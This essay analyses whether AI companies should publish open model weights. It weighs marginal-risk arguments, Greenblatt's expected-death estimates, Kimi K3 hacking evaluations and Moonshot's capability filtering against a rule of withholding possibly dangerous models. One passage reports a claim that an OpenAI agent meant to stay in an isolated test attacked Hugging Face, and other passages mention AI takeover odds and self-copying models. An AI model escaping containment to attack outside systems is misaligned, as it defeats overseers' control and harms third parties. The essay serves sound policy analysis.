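Meta might be able to argue, as it did for Code World Model, that a release would add little to the risk from existing open models. In April it had tested the first Muse Spark and three unnamed open-source models on difficult steps in making and using chemical and biological weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7 per cent on chemical threats, 50.0 on biological threats and 92.0 on carrying out an operation. The strongest of the open-source models scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0. If version 1.2 is similar, publishing it may add only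 modestly to what people could already download, and Stein-Perlman had conceded that this might make a release acceptable. But he was discussing a model that Meta had found to be weaker than other open models. Meta promotes Muse Spark Open as the most capable open-weight model from the United States, so to make the same argument it would have to point to stronger open models from other countries.

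Meta has not gone back to publishing everything. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. It is also keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, gave security and performance as the reasons. Meta may be following a safety rule or protecting a product. The promised evaluation report could help outsiders tell which, if Meta explains how version 1.2 met a threshold that version 1.1 met only with monitoring.

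## The case for open weights and how far it answers him

Very few defenders of open weights have replied to Stein-Perlman by name. Most argue instead against government bans, or against the general view that powerful models should stay on their developers' computers. His rule is advice to companies and covers only models that might be dangerous, so these arguments count against a rule like his only if they hold for those models.

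### Marginal risk

Many defenders of open weights judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine or an existing model, publishing one more model does little damage, and withholding it deprives everyone else of its use. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took this approach in its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

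NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater when the weights are public than when they are private. It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models. And it must go beyond the risk from weights that people can already download, because nobody can recall those. In 2024, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the risks. It also cautioned that its method does not imply that it is "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" whenever equally unsafe systems exist.

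The caution is needed because small steps add up. Suppose the models people can download today create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills thousands. Companies agree to publish a new model only if it raises that chance by no more than a tenth over the best open model. A new model comes out every month, and each one uses the full allowance. After *n* releases the yearly chance is

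0.001 × 1.1ⁿ,

or about 3.1 in 1,000 after one year and 9.8 in 1,000 after two. The danger has grown almost tenfold, though every company kept to the agreement.

Suppose the companies had instead agreed on a ceiling of 3 in 1,000. The first eleven releases would pass and the twelfth would fail. The twelfth model's developer could fairly complain that it adds less than 0.3 in 1,000 to the existing risk. But the ceiling would stop the risk from growing further, which the step-by-step test never does.

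Stein-Perlman's October 2024 rule works like the ceiling, though he leaned towards the step-by-step test for Code World Model. The marginal argument is hard to answer for a model clearly weaker than existing open ones, because withholding it protects almost nobody. The argument is much less convincing for the strongest open model of its day.

Real steps from one model to the next can also be large. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test simulated an attack on a company's network, ending with the theft of data. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model most capable at hacking as of June 2026, had averaged step 11, and the leading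 American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the averages understate the differences.

K3 was much better at hacking than earlier open models. It gave attackers no ability that closed models didn't already offer, but no company could monitor its use or withdraw it. Anyone defending or condemning the release by what it added first has to choose whether to compare K3 with open or closed models.

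### Research, control and power

K3 also prompted the largest public defence of open weights so far. American officials were considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and technology companies responded with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

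The signatories argue that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs and avoid depending on one supplier. The letter acknowledges "real and distinct risks" but points out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that defenders need models as good as those attackers use.

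Recent events support parts of this argument. In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic had no practical way to apply the restriction on a shared service, so it switched both models off worldwide, The Next Web reported. People running an open model would have kept their copies. Closed models have also caused harm. According to Mark Zuckerberg, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Hugging Face then used open models to repair the weaknesses.

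But most of the benefits in the letter come from models that Stein-Perlman's rule would let a company publish. A hospital that wants to keep its records private doesn't usually need a model that can help design a pathogen. The signatories don't say what a company should do with a model that might have that ability.

Zuckerberg goes further in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. A year after urging caution about open release (Fortune, 2025), he argues that the greatest danger is a few companies training very powerful AI and keeping it for themselves. He writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when wrong, but justice would be fairer if everyone had one. He adds that one person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their systems.

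This is mainly an argument for wide access, which a company can give through an API. Meta itself plans to offer free services to billions of people. Publishing weights also protects users if a company later withdraws access or changes the terms, and that protection matters more as people come to depend on AI.

The comparison with lawyers also assumes that defenders can respond about as fast as attackers. That may be true of much software, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that in biology, AI could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* warns that many people would die before a vaccine was ready. Zuckerberg answers that such attacks have been rare, that governments should control dangerous materials, and that society should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Casey Newton,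 whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg has no plan for "a harm we can't iterate our way out of". The objection is stronger for published weights because nobody can recall them.

Scott Alexander gives a better reason to wait in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. A small attack at that earlier stage would frighten governments into acting while the models already released were only mildly dangerous. He concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between those two stages. But he expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and he thinks hacking would alarm the public even without a bioterrorist attack. Stein-Perlman's doubts about preventing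 misuse may rest on similar reasoning.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shares Stein-Perlman's concern about AI takeover but reaches a different conclusion about weights. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This average comes mostly from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic.

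He compares this with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed models have good safeguards. He assumes that open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total must also depend on the "somewhat more" and on deadlier pandemics. He does not show the rest of the calculation. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

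Greenblatt estimates the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing weights are that large. He still thinks publication would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of people, through takeover and other causes. Open models could reduce those later deaths by letting outside researchers retrain models and study their inner workings, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

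The case depends heavily on these beliefs. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion, so a year of open release would offset its 100,000 expected deaths if it reduced the later deaths by one part in 16,000, or about 0.006 per cent. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and open release might instead increase the later deaths, since Greenblatt accepts that open models could also help outsiders make AI more powerful. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would need a far larger effect to justify the same 100,000 deaths.

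Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, which he says would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thinks people worried about takeover should not argue against them. For example, he says they should not recommend that companies adopt a policy of withholding the weights of models that can substantially help amateurs make such weapons. Stein-Perlman recommends almost exactly this policy.

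Greenblatt says open weights would be much less valuable if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, which Stein-Perlman also asks for. One reader doubted the research benefit, saying that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. Greenblatt also thinks publishing weights will probably be bad once models make AI research progress about 1.5 times faster, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Stein-Perlman worries about the spread of research-accelerating AI too, so their disagreement is limited to models that are dangerous in biology but have not reached either threshold.

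That point may be close. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### Whether one company's restraint matters

If a company withholds its weights, a competitor may soon publish a similar model. The Decoder reported that K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, though it was far behind them in hacking and mathematics. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. If the public will have access to the same abilities by next spring anyway, withholding the weights now may seem pointless.

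But the gap exists largely because the leading companies do not publish their best models. If they did, the public would have those abilities four to seven months sooner. At Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 expected deaths a year, a frontier company that published the first such model that early would cause roughly 33,000 to 58,000 additional expected deaths. His figure is too uncertain to take these totals literally, but they show that a short delay can prevent many deaths if the danger is as large as he thinks.

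The delay helps more against some threats than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders early access to models that are good at hacking, so that the defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. A few months helps much less if the defence is a new vaccine. If a company's model is already weaker than the best open one, withholding it gains the public hardly any time, so the argument from futility is much stronger for that company than for one at the frontier.

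API access does not protect the whole lead either. Competitors can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If so, a company that follows Stein-Perlman's rule also has to detect large-scale copying through its API, or withholding the weights will gain it less time.

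Nathan Lambert, a prominent supporter of open models, doubts that publishing weights would give everyone a working frontier system. He wrote *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* for Interconnects in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that it offered to only a few partners. Lambert argues that a working system also needs a great deal of computing power and software that gives the model suitable tools. He guessed that a model of that size might need about 100 high-end chips, at around $10,000 a day. He wrote that an open version would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager", though it would strengthen the best attackers.

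Lambert is right that downloading a model does not give someone a finished weapon, and these costs would exclude many amateurs, though not a well-funded criminal group. The costs can also fall quickly. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released six months later, can run on two high-end desktop computers. The British and American testers also found that K3, given direction and initial network access, could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems. University researchers and small companies would face the same costs as attackers, so to the extent that the costs reduce the danger of publishing, they also reduce its benefits.

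Lambert accepts that hacking may turn out to be a "red line" above which publishing a model is morally grey. He thinks open models take 6 to 18 months to catch up, and he calls this delay "a total blessing" because it gives people time to study new abilities first. He mainly opposes a general ban, which he expects would hand influence over open AI to another country. That is a serious objection to a national law, but a weaker one to advice to a company about one dangerous model.

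### Removing dangerous skills before release

Stein-Perlman's rule would let a company publish a model's weights if the company could first reliably remove the model's dangerous capabilities.

Moonshot tried something like this with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, still well above K3's 33 per cent.

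The filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only 9.5 of the 57.5 points that the score would otherwise have gained from one model to the next, about a sixth. The public still got a model that was far better at the test than K3. Moonshot deserves credit for measuring the effect and publishing an unflattering result, but a score of 81 per cent is poor evidence that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills.

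Hacking may be especially hard to filter out because it relies heavily on ordinary programming. Lambert guesses that a model could learn most hacking skills by becoming superhuman at coding, which is also what Moonshot's customers want. Even if the company removed examples of attacks, it could hardly remove the model's ability to read a program and notice a mistake.

Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Leaving attack material out of that later training would not remove what the base had already learned. Someone who downloads the model could also train it on the missing material, so the 81 per cent may understate what an attacker could get from it.

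Filtering could work better in biology, where a company can leave specialised virology out of the training data without making the model much worse at programming. But Greenblatt guesses that it would cut the risk from an open model only by a factor of two or three, because terrorists could train the model on the missing data. That would reduce his own estimate to between about 33,000 and 50,000 expected deaths a year. He still thinks companies should filter, since the burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent. To satisfy Stein-Perlman, a company would need to show that the dangerous ability stays low after skilled people have tried to restore it.

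### Who decides what is dangerous

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Three days after it appeared, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities are a public good". He wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to exempt weaker ones. He says the tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

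His position is close to Stein-Perlman's, but "don't have" does not specify what to do when tests are inconclusive. Under Stein-Perlman's "might have," the company would keep the weights private in that case. Alexander also found Amodei's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If they do, a company could praise open weights in general and still object to every leading open model.

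The signatories of the industry letter want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That threshold would come much later than Stein-Perlman's, since someone might have to suffer the harm before a company withheld a model's weights. Zuckerberg wants Meta's board to approve the company's release criteria and check that each model meets them. Amodei prefers mandatory testing, which he thinks would have to include China to work.

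Anthropic has also objected to a limit set by someone else. When the US government restricted its models in June, the company called the order disproportionate and said the ability in question was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A developer of open weights could make the same marginal-risk argument.

The British and American testers assessed K3 while Moonshot was still offering it only as a service, with the weights due by 27 July. They found that it could attack weakly defended companies, and Moonshot published the weights. No one had agreed beforehand what result should stop the release. Stein-Perlman's rule would not have settled whether to release the weights either, because he has never said how much hacking ability counts as dangerous.
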